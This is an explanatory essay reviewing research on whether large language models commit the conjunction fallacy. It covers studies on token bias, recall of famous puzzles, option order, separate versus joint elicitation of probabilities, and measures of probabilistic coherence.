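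### The noise account applied to language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) extended this line of work to language models, which are now several generations old. They asked the models for the probabilities of related events and combined the answers using identities like Costello and Watts's, which equal zero when the probabilities are coherent. The results often differed from zero, in systematic ways that resembled people's deviations. The models' answers to repeated questions about the same event varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

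Sampling would explain that shape, because the share of hits in N random cases has a variance of P(1 − P) / N, which is largest when P is 0.5 and zero when P is 0 or 1. Costello and Watts's original model instead gives every event the same variance, because all the randomness comes from misreading a fixed memory. Zhu and Griffiths therefore drew a parallel with the Bayesian sampler. They argued that a model trained to predict the next word is implicitly doing Bayesian inference about what could have produced the text so far, and that its probability judgements may be pulled towards 0.5 in the same way.

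The parallel with human judgement rests on the models' answers, which other processes could also produce. Any scale that stops at 0 and 1 leaves less room for variation near its ends. The Irish weather study showed that averaging can satisfy an identity that noise also satisfies. An overall likeness to human incoherence also can't show whether a model prefers well-supported additions to probable ones. Testing that would require questions built like the one about the violinist.

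## Recognising a famous puzzle

Another advantage of unfamiliar questions, such as the one about the violinist, is that their answers are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. A model may have memorised the answer to the Linda problem, so a correct response can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be applying the conjunction rule or only remembering the puzzle. If a model that applies the rule gets the Linda question right 99% of the time, and a model that only remembers the puzzle does so 95% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability that this model applies the rule from 50% to 51%. On a new question that a model relying on memory would get right only half the time, a correct answer raises that probability to 66%. Researchers have therefore changed the puzzle to see whether models still answer correctly.

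### Changing the names and the story

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when someone changes words that don't affect the logic. In their best-known test, nine models answered 500 new conjunction questions twice, first with the Linda problem as an example at the start of the prompt, and then with a similar problem about a man called Bob.

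GPT-4 Turbo got 110 questions right only after the Linda example and 13 right only after the Bob example. If the choice of example made no difference, those 123 questions should have split about evenly. For Mistral Large, the split was 286 to 18. GPT-4o did no better after the Linda example when it answered directly (14 to 18), but it did when prompted to think step by step (64 to 22).

The two examples differ in more than the name, though Jiang and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Linda" with "Bob". Bob studied environmental science, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company and belongs to an environmental group, or that he works for a renewable energy company. The longer option comes first, and the question asks which is "more possible". The shorter option also suits Bob, whereas "bank teller" doesn't suit Linda. Only the Linda example shows that the right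 answer can fit the description badly, and this may be what helped the models.

Another test changed the name of the person in each question. In one, Taylor Swift will tour in 2027, and the model has to judge whether it is more likely that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets. The changed version replaces her with someone called Lauren. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got 21 of 100 such questions right only with the unknown name and 5 right only with the celebrity's. Across all models and prompt styles, the difference was significant in 19 of 54 comparisons.

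Jiang and colleagues treat the name as irrelevant because the conjunction rule holds for both Swift and Lauren. But the name does affect how likely the singer is to sell a million tickets. Someone who takes the short option to mean "a flop, and no recovery" should choose the conjunction for Swift, who would probably recover, and the short option for an unknown singer. The intent reading therefore predicts the same shift when the name changes.

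Replacing a relevant added detail with a random one had the largest effect. Of 400 questions, GPT-4o got 360 right only with the random detail and 5 right only with the relevant one. A model that always applied the conjunction rule would do equally well on both. But the result fits both faulty reasoning and the exclusive reading, in which the option without the detail is taken to rule it out. A random detail removes the resemblance that could mislead a faulty reasoner, and it also makes the conjunction a poor choice on the exclusive reading.

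Some of these questions also left very little room for a serious mistake, because the two options had nearly the same probability. In one story, a hungry woman opens her refrigerator and finds nothing. The short option is that she will buy food, and the longer one adds a reason that almost follows from the story, such as that she had nothing to eat at home. When given three examples, GPT-4o answered almost every question correctly, whichever detail the question contained.

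### Knowing the rule and applying it

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, tested four models on the conjunction rule with and without a story. Without a story, they told the models that independent events A and B have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and asked whether B or "A and B" is more probable. All four answered correctly. On conjunction questions in story form, PaLM 2 got 2% right, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 got 20%, and GPT-3.5 got 31%. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the rule but answered by resemblance when the question came as a story.

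One of their published examples weakens that conclusion. They described Bill, the unimaginative man from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and asked GPT-4 to rank statements by "the degree to which Bill resembles the typical member of that class". GPT-4 ranked "an accountant who plays jazz" above "plays jazz", which they scored as wrong. But the conjunction rule doesn't apply to resemblance, and Bill may well resemble an accountant who plays jazz more than he resembles the average jazz player, so GPT-4's ranking may be a correct answer to the question.

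A model also had to reproduce the answer key's full ranking, which put "accountant" first, "plays jazz" second and the conjunction third. A model that obeyed the conjunction rule but ranked "plays jazz" above "accountant" would have lost the mark.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 hints. Asking it to use its knowledge of probability left its score on the conjunction questions at 20%, but reminding it of the conjunction rule raised the score to 40%. If GPT-4 had only misunderstood what kind of answer the tester wanted, the general hint should have helped too. This is some evidence that its reasoning was flawed, though a hint about probability can't clarify a question about resemblance.

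When LLaMA 2 reasoned step by step, it got 31% of the conjunction questions right. One of the researchers, who had expertise in psychology, read its reasoning and judged it faulty in more than two-fifths of those correct answers.

### Replacing loaded words with codes

If particular words trigger the error, hiding them should reduce it. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) tested this in *Meaningless is better*, using a scenario that Suri and colleagues wrote to avoid the familiar Linda text. In the scenario, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. The options are that she is an artist, or that she is an artist who likes to read. The researchers replaced the suggestive words with codes, such as "b321" for "artist". One of the two coded versions had more neutral descriptions, such as "a location" for the café, than the other.

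| Correct answers | Original words (20 attempts) | Codes with descriptions (10 attempts) | Codes without descriptions (10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct answers rose from 0 of 80 on the original puzzle to 13 of 40 with both codes and descriptions, and 14 of 40 with codes alone. Gemini declined to choose in 19 of its 20 attempts at the original, and these refusals counted as wrong. When the researchers kept the ordinary words and added only the descriptions, all 40 answers were wrong, so the codes made a difference.

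The totals are similar, but the descriptions had opposite effects on GPT-4, which went from one correct answer to ten, and Gemini, which went from ten to none. A model that had grasped the rule once the distracting words were gone should have passed both versions. These models seem instead to have been sensitive to small changes in an odd-looking prompt.

The codes also hide how likely the added event is. A woman reading in a café probably likes to read, so the exclusive reading strongly favours the conjunction in the original. Nobody can say how likely "4l5i" is, although both coded versions mention that it may be linked to what the woman is doing. A prompt full of codes also looks like a logic exercise, which suggests the asker wants a literal answer. Chadimová and colleagues show that wording matters, but not whether it affected the models' reasoning or their interpretation of the question.

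### Puzzles whose famous answer is wrong

Recall is easier to detect when a puzzle's wording stays familiar but the right answer changes, because a model that relies on memory should then give the original answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* used this method on 97 well-known puzzles, each edited slightly to make the answer obvious.

In the altered Linda question, the sketch ends by saying that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The first option is that she is a bank teller, and the second is that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is certain, because the question states it. OpenAI's o1 chose "bank teller". It identified the Linda problem, listed the two options from what it called the "classic form", and explained that adding a condition can never make an event more likely. That explanation was correct but did not apply, because neither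 of the options it was given was a conjunction.

Recall explains this answer better than the alternatives do. Judging by resemblance can't explain it, because the sketch fits a feminist better than a bank teller. The exclusive reading can't either, because it would make "bank teller" even less likely. A more charitable explanation is that o1 treated the puzzle as miscopied and answered the intended version, but the extra sentence in the sketch looks deliberate, and o1 didn't mention a mistake.

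All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%, o1 from 87% to 60%, and o3, which had the smallest drop, from 88% to 74%. The researchers also read the solutions, and in 38 of o1's 97 they found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of those 38, o1 gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

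Another six of the 38 still reached the right answer. One puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can all turn maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. o1 correctly said that they can all match, but it used an argument about remainders that proves the original version impossible. In this version, the argument only rules out one obstacle, which doesn't prove that they can all match.

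To check whether the models could handle the easy logic, the researchers moved 64 of the altered puzzles to new settings, turning the chameleons into football fans, for example. Every model did better, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

The way the researchers selected puzzles probably exaggerates these differences. Their instructions were to keep editing a puzzle until large models gave the old answer. They also used models to write the new settings, and discarded any version that the model couldn't solve itself. The results show that recall can override an easy inference, but not how often it would after an ordinary edit.

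Models from early 2026 had a similar weakness. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight companies, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were nearly perfect on classic probability puzzles, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the same puzzles were disguised. Some of the stronger models still recognised the source, so the disguised versions don't completely rule out recall.

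One disguised version of the Monty Hall problem also reverses its answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens another door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, but only half as likely if they had picked the car. The first door therefore has a 2/3 probability of hiding the valuable sheep, so the contestant should stay, but several models' answer was to switch.

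Recall also affects results on ordinary exams. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Average accuracy in law and ethics was 20 percentage points lower when the questions were worded indirectly than with the original wording.

### Jev on 30 new scenarios

The sharpest contrast on conjunction questions comes from Imperatrice and colleagues, who found that Jev gave 500 correct answers to a classic question and 500 wrong answers to an edited one. Both questions had the same structure, comparing a person's occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group.

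Jev also outputs a confidence score, which averaged about 95% on the edited question. With two options, this score comes from doubling the higher probability and subtracting one, so a user can't tell from it whether the probabilities are wrong.

The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, language, wording, grammatical quality and the plausibility of the added event. Jev answered each one 500 times, half the time with the options reversed. It was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It got nine scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time. Its answers to the other ten were mixed, and the reported totals imply that about 28% of them were correct.

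Chance variation in the answers can't explain nine scenarios with 500 errors each. But the overall rate of 54% is less precise than one might expect from 15,000 responses, because asking the same question repeatedly reveals little about the error rate on other questions. If the scenarios had been a random sample of possible conjunction questions, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. They weren't, so a different set could have given a very different rate.

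Imperatrice and colleagues say their results do not establish that Jev memorised the classic question. They present the pair of questions as a counterexample to the idea that success on one version carries over to another, not as an estimate of how Jev does on conjunction questions in general. They also ran the classic and edited versions at different times and can't rule out that the service changed in between, though they know of no evidence that it did.

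Jev answers with a probability distribution over the options, which can suggest that the shorter option excludes the longer one. The format can't be the whole explanation, since Jev gave the correct option an average probability of about 90% on the classic question in the same format. But if Jev recalled that answer, its success doesn't show how it interprets the format on a new question.

### The order of the options

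Across the 30 scenarios, Jev was right in 52% of responses when the short option came first and 40% when the conjunction came first. Twenty scenarios always produced the same result, so the whole difference comes from the other ten, where it averages about 37 percentage points. In two of those ten, accuracy was 0% in one order and 100% in the other. A tester who used only one order could have concluded that Jev always follows the rule in those two scenarios, or that it never does.

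*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examines this weakness in language models adapted to work like Jev. An adapted model reads the question and all the options at once, and its answer is based on the probability it assigns to each option's letter as the next piece of text. The researchers gave such models sorting tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, and found that shuffling the options made the answers unreliable. They compared this method with judging each option alone, where order can't affect the result.

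Jev has no general preference for whichever option comes first, though such a preference would explain its conjunction results. Imperatrice and colleagues also asked it to choose between a programme that eliminates one risk and another that prevents more harm overall. Jev chose the one that prevents more harm in 99.6% of responses when it came second and 65.6% when it came first.

The order could also affect how a reader understands the short option. Someone who has just read "a bank teller and a feminist" has more reason to take "a bank teller" to mean "only a bank teller". The order of the pointing tasks had a similar effect on the children in Politzer's experiment. Jev made more errors when the conjunction came first, as this explanation predicts.

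A tester could distinguish the two explanations by adding "whether or not she is a feminist" to the short option and reversing the order again. The effect of order should disappear if order matters only because it encourages the exclusive reading, but remain if Jev favours one position on these questions.

### Recognition as a clue to what the asker wants

A model that relies on memory will do well on the Linda problem and worse on new versions, but so could a model that infers the questioner's intent without relying on a memorised answer. Someone who types out the Linda problem word for word is almost certainly asking about the conjunction rule, not about Linda, so a model that recognises the text has good reason to answer literally. It has no such reason when the story is new and the person unfamiliar, so it may answer as it would in ordinary conversation.

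If a model solves the famous puzzle but fails when the wording is new, its success didn't generalise, though the failure doesn't show why. The model may have remembered the famous answer and misjudged the probabilities when it had to work them out. Or it may have taken the famous question literally and the new one conversationally.

The same ambiguity affects the first test by Jiang and colleagues. Starting a prompt with the Linda problem reminds the model of a rule, but also shows it that the next question probably tests that rule. In another test, they told models that the question was "a Linda Problem designed to explore the concept of the conjunction fallacy". Such hints improved the results significantly. This one gives the asker's purpose but not the rule, though a model that knows the name can recall the rule from it. A stronger hint explained the rule and told the model to always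 choose the single event, so a model could succeed just by following the instruction.

Jev's 30 scenarios may contain better evidence, because the plausibility of the added event varied among them. Imperatrice and colleagues don't report how the error rate changed with plausibility, but they have released their data. If the nine scenarios that Jev always got wrong include added events that are unlikely even for someone in the stated occupation, the exclusive reading can't justify those answers. If all nine have added events that are more likely than not, that reading remains a possible explanation.

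## Asking for each probability in a separate conversation

The exclusive reading, in which "bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist, depends on the respondent seeing that option beside the longer one. A tester can remove the contrast through separate elicitation, which means asking for each probability in its own conversation and comparing the two afterwards. In joint elicitation, the respondent sees both statements in the same prompt.

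If the conjunction still gets the higher probability when the two statements appear in separate conversations, the contrast between them can't be the cause. A tester can learn more by also asking for both probabilities together. The error should be more common in that joint format if the contrast causes it, but less common if respondents overlook the conjunction rule, because seeing both statements may remind them that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

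Asking people for each probability separately requires two groups, because anyone who had answered one question would remember it when answering the other. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a tester can ask the same model both questions in separate conversations.

### Different questions for different people

Tversky and Kahneman called the two-group version an indirect test. In one such test, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel (about 2,000 words), and another group estimated how many seven-letter words had "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the second number can't be smaller. But the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n". The result was similar for seven-letter words ending in "ly" (8.8) and those with "l"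 as the sixth letter (4.4).

The likely cause was that "ing" words are easier to recall. When students had 60 seconds to list words of one kind or the other, they produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and 2.9 words with "n" in sixth place.

The intent reading is hard to apply here because the questions contain neither "probable" nor "and", there is no character sketch whose purpose people might try to infer, and each person saw only one option. The experiment therefore shows that people can break the conjunction rule without misunderstanding the question, but not that they do so in the Linda problem, where the difficulty isn't recalling words.

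In the indirect version of the Linda problem, one group ranked a list that included the conjunction, and another ranked a list that included "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement" as separate items. The other five items were the same on both lists. Tversky and Kahneman compared average ranks in direct and indirect tests, for Linda and for Bill, at three levels of statistical training. The conjunction ranked above its less likely conjunct in all 12 comparisons.

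This version is harder to interpret than the one about words. The second group never saw the conjunction, but its list still included "bank teller" and "feminist" as separate items, which some readers may have taken as competing descriptions. People also ranked each statement against the fillers, so the results are not probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group can't have understood "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement.

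However, the longer forecast also gave the second group a plausible cause of a diplomatic break, an invasion. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion might reasonably raise their estimate after reading about it. In that case, the first group failed to imagine a likely cause, but no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. This objection is weaker for Linda, since the suggestion that she is a feminist doesn't give anyone a new reason to think she works in a bank.

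### What separate asking leaves open

Asking for each probability separately removes one inference but leaves others. Someone asked only about "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" can still take "probable" to mean "believable", and can still look for an answer that makes the description of her relevant.

Asking separately also adds a complication with models, because their answers vary from one conversation to the next. In the earlier example of a noisy model, the conjunction received the higher probability in about 24% of attempts when the errors were independent. Two estimates in the same reply are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the conjunction receives the higher probability in only about 1% of attempts, although the model is no better at judging Linda or applying the rule.

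A higher rate of errors in separate conversations can therefore come from noise alone. The average difference between the two answers is a safer measure because random errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it stays at 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01 in both cases.

### Separate and joint elicitation compared

Jhang (2026) used that average to compare the two methods in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang wrote 35 new conjunction problems, 15 about pairs of events and 20 about people. Each problem about a person has a character sketch, a trait that fits it and a less likely fact. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen. The conjunction is that he works as a long-distance truck driver and is a member of a birdwatching club.

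The models judged the probability of four statements for each problem: each conjunct, the conjunction, and a statement that at least one of the two conjuncts was true. They did this once with each statement in a separate conversation and once with all four in a single prompt. Jhang then subtracted the probability of the less likely conjunct from that of the conjunction. The conjunction rule requires this excess to be zero or negative. The averages below are in percentage points and cover the 20 problems about people. The last column was calculated before rounding.

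| Model and setting | Excess when asked separately | Excess when asked jointly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |

In the first four rows, the excess was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the models judged each statement separately. These differences were statistically clear, but all were below 5 points, the smallest difference of interest Jhang had set in advance. None of the four averages clearly broke the rule, even in separate conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort, the conjunction was on average clearly below its less likely conjunct.

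A threshold of 5 percentage points is lenient for statements this improbable. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the conjunction about Tomasz a probability of 2%, so two extra points would double the estimate. Jhang also tested the average excess, not the number of errors, and the average can be negative even if the conjunction got the higher probability on some problems.

The last two rows, for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, show a much larger effect. Jhang reports these results only descriptively, because the formal tests of this comparison didn't include either model. When the models judged the statements separately, both rated conjunctions well above the less likely conjunct on average, and the 95% intervals for both average differences exclude zero. Because they hadn't seen the other option, they couldn't have inferred "and not a birdwatcher" from it. Noise that affects both answers equally doesn't explain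 the result either, since it can narrow the gap between them but not reverse it.

Both models stopped making the error, on average, when they could see the statements together. The exclusive reading predicts the opposite, so it can't be the main cause of their errors on these problems. More likely, seeing the statements side by side helped the models keep their answers consistent.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the original Linda question. Jhang's joint prompt asked for four numbers, including one for "B or A (or both)", which makes it obvious that the two facts can overlap, and the whole prompt looks like a logic exercise. A choice between two options, only one of which mentions feminism, invites the exclusive reading much more strongly. Jhang also notes that the two methods differ in both the number of conversations and what the model can see, so the comparison doesn't isolate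 the effect of seeing the rule at work.

The study was designed mainly to test whether models do better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. For the conjunction about Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol's five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%, almost the same as its single answer. Across the problems, giving five estimates had no confirmed effect on the excess in either method.

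Another of Jhang's experiments examined whether separate answers are less accurate. Four other model configurations, including a Qwen3-8B service, estimated the probabilities of three mutually exclusive options in problems where the true probabilities were known. When they had to give three numbers totalling 100%, they were off by 8.7 points on average. When they gave three numbers freely in one reply and Jhang rescaled them to total 100%, the average error was 7.4 points. When the rescaled numbers came from separate conversations, it was 7.0 points, which isn't significantly different from 7.4. Separate answers therefore seem no less accurate after rescaling, but rescaling works only if exactly one option must be true, which isn't so for the two Linda statements.

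### GPT-5 with a limited memory

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with human participants in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, using an approach that falls between the two methods. The human data came from Huang and colleagues, who had surveyed 553 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person estimated 78 probabilities of Biden or Trump winning particular states, such as Biden winning Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. The researchers prompted it to answer intuitively, as if nobody knew the result yet.

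People rated the conjunction as more probable than at least one of its conjuncts in 58.5% of their judgements, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. People rated it above *both* conjuncts in 37% of their errors, compared with only 0.5% of GPT-5's errors.

GPT-5 answered one question at a time with only its last seven questions and answers in context, a limit meant to imitate human working memory. It answered six questions about single states first, then 72 about combinations. All the single-state answers had dropped out of context by the eighth combination, so GPT-5 answered about nine-tenths of the combination questions without them.

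The exclusive reading is unlikely to have caused GPT-5's errors, given the order of the questions. When GPT-5 estimated the probability of Biden winning Ohio, no question had yet combined two states, so it had no reason to read this as "Ohio but not Missouri". But GPT-5 was also playing a person, so some of its errors may have been imitations of human mistakes.

Many of the errors may also have been small, since rating a conjunction even slightly above one of its conjuncts counted as an error. GPT-5's averages imply that it gave Trump about a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 91% chance of winning Missouri. A Republican who wins Ohio will nearly always win Missouri, which is more Republican, so winning both is almost as likely as winning Ohio. A slip of one or two points is then enough to produce an error. Small slips could also explain some of the human participants' errors, but not easily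 those where they rated a conjunction above both conjuncts.

GPT-5 also broke the matching rule for "or" in 18.7% of judgements, rating "A or B" below A or below B. The simulated people who made more of one error made more of the other, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among the real participants. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both of GPT-5's errors, but arithmetic might be enough to explain the link. If a model's answers satisfy the rule that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), then:

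P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B)

Whenever the probability of "A and B" is too high by some amount, the probability of "A or B" is then too low by the same amount, so both error rates include the same inconsistency.

### A test with one question per message

*OptimismBench* probably asked for each probability separately in its conjunction questions, since its standard template puts one scenario and one question in each message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, like Claude Opus 4.6, made no conjunction errors in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. *OptimismBench* also tested Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini in nine other languages, and none had an error rate above 15% in any language.

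These rates are less precise than they look. The test has 50 items in English, but the questions form only 10 sets, and every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, so each rate is probably based on about 20 comparisons. A model that made no errors in 20 comparisons could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The instructions also helped by telling the models that they were taking part in a probability study and defining the scale, with 0 as virtually impossible, 50 as equally likely and unlikely, and 100 as virtually certain. These details make it harder to interpret "probable" loosely, so the models might do worse when someone asks casually.

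The same five models were much less consistent on a different test, which strengthened or weakened the evidence for an event step by step. Their estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. A model can therefore obey the conjunction rule without giving coherent probabilities in general.

In its main experiment, *OptimismBench* asked models separately about success and failure, for example whether a student would pass an exam and whether the student would not pass. The two answers should total 100%, but GPT-5.4's totalled 110% on average and Claude Opus 4.6's totalled 95%. In the election study, GPT-5's estimates for Biden and Trump in the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, but its first answer was still in its context when it gave the second. The models and questions were different, but Jhang's experiment found the same pattern, in which answers were more consistent when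 they were in the model's context together.

### Wording noise and lasting inconsistency

When a model's separate answers conflict, rewording the questions may remove the conflict. Potash developed a way to measure how much of the conflict depends on the wording and how much remains when the wording changes.

The test uses the law of total probability, which states that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In one problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. From its track record and the other reports, the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Its overall probability of closing is therefore:

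0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared the direct answer with the total calculated from the other answers. The difference *r* is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and fewer near 0% or 100%.

For some problems, Potash used three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each of these problems then has three values of *r*, with a mean *m*. The two parts of the inconsistency are:

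(wording noise)² = average over problems of the variance of the three values

(lasting part)² = average over problems of *m*² − (wording noise)² / 3

The subtraction is needed because averaging three answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. If the result is negative, the lasting part counts as zero. Suppose a model's differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every problem. Its wording noise is 0.1 and the lasting part is about 0.40, so asking again wouldn't help much. If the differences are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the wording noise is 0.4 and the lasting part is zero. Averaging several answers would then remove most of the inconsistency.

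| Model | Average size of the difference | Wording noise | Lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average differences of less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM look equally inconsistent in the first column, but much more of Gemini's inconsistency lasts. The lasting part was statistically clear for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol. The estimates are rough because they come from only 57 problems. The true value for Opus, for example, could be as high as 0.14.

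Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same problem, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers than the others.

An inconsistency that persists across all three wordings isn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning, because a model that interprets the question in the same unintended way each time will give equally stable answers. The method can rule out sensitivity to wording as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish faulty reasoning from an unintended interpretation of the question.

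It would also need a change to work on the Linda problem. The conjunction rule only sets an upper limit on the probability of the conjunction, so even a coherent model will give "bank teller" and the conjunction different probabilities. But the probability that Linda is a bank teller should equal the probability that she is a feminist bank teller plus the probability that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. A tester could ask for all three separately, in several wordings, and apply the same formulas to the difference between the first probability and the sum of the other two.

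### Claims built from conjunctions

Some of Potash's problems come closer to the conjunction error. They use claims that combine several statements, such as that a company is based in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author's books cover certain subjects. Invented names replace the real ones so that models can't answer from memory.

On these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were higher than its calculated totals, by an average of 0.22 when the problem stated all the relevant probabilities. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were lower than its calculated totals, by an average of 0.32 when the problem described the probabilities only in words. Potash notes that Haiku's result is what one would expect from a model that overestimates conjunctions relative to their parts, and that Gemini's result shows that not all language models do this.

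The lean by itself doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. Across all the problems where Haiku's two numbers were far apart, its direct answer was usually closer to the truth than its calculated total, so Haiku may have misjudged the pieces rather than the conjunction. Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth than its calculated total. Neither lean is itself a conjunction error, because a direct answer can be higher than the calculated total and still be lower than the probability of every conjunct.

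In all seven models, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the two estimates differed more, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the difference was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates of the same quantity can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. Testers can still use a large difference as a warning sign, because they can calculate it without knowing the right answer. A small difference is less informative, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

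## What a model's explanations and word probabilities reveal

The tests so far change the question and compare the answers. A tester can also ask respondents how they understood the question. With a model, the tester can read its written reasoning and the probabilities it computes for each word. This evidence might help when rewording doesn't, for instance if a model misreads every wording in the same way.

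### Asking people what they understood

Tversky and Kahneman ran a check of this kind with questions about the tennis player Björn Borg. A group of 93 people thought it more probable that he would lose the first set of a Wimbledon final but win the match than that he would lose the first set. The researchers also asked people to mark which sequences of won and lost sets fitted each statement. People applied the statements literally and counted matches that Borg went on to win under "lose the first set".

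Tentori and colleagues instead asked whether "X and Y" implies X. According to Hertwig and colleagues, most participants agreed that it does, but still gave "X and Y" the higher probability. Anyone who agrees can't be using "and" to add two groups together or to state a condition. They could take it to mean "and therefore", but giving "X and Y" the higher probability would still be an error. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that errors remained common in experiments with checks like these.

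Hertwig and colleagues found more misunderstanding in their own checks, which used paraphrases and shaded diagrams. Of the 59 people who estimated how many women were "bank tellers and active feminists", 27 asked the experimenter what "and" meant. The experimenter told them to use whatever interpretation seemed most appropriate. Those questions are better evidence of ambiguity than the diagrams people shaded afterwards, because people asked them before they had an answer to defend. When the wording was "feminist bank tellers", all 30 people shaded the overlap or part of it.

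Hertwig and colleagues also tested whether people pick a paraphrase to justify an answer they have already given. They asked 50 more students how they understood the sentence about smoking and the tobacco tax, without asking for a probability. Of these, 54% preferred a causal or temporal paraphrase, almost the same as the 55% among students who had already chosen the conjunction. So the students who made the error don't seem to have picked a paraphrase to justify it.

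### Asking a model what it understood

After a model makes the error, a tester can ask it in the same conversation why it chose that answer. But the answer is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the model is likely to give a reason that fits the answer, whether or not that reason helped produce it. The tester can check for this by editing the conversation so that the model appears to have chosen "bank teller", then asking why. If the model gives reasons for that choice just as readily, its explanations are weak evidence of how it chose.

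In a new conversation, where the model's earlier answer can't influence its reply, the tester can show it the sketch and both statements and ask whether "Linda is a bank teller" leaves open whether she is a feminist. The reply shows how the model interprets the statement when asked about its meaning, but the model may not have used that interpretation when it chose the conjunction.

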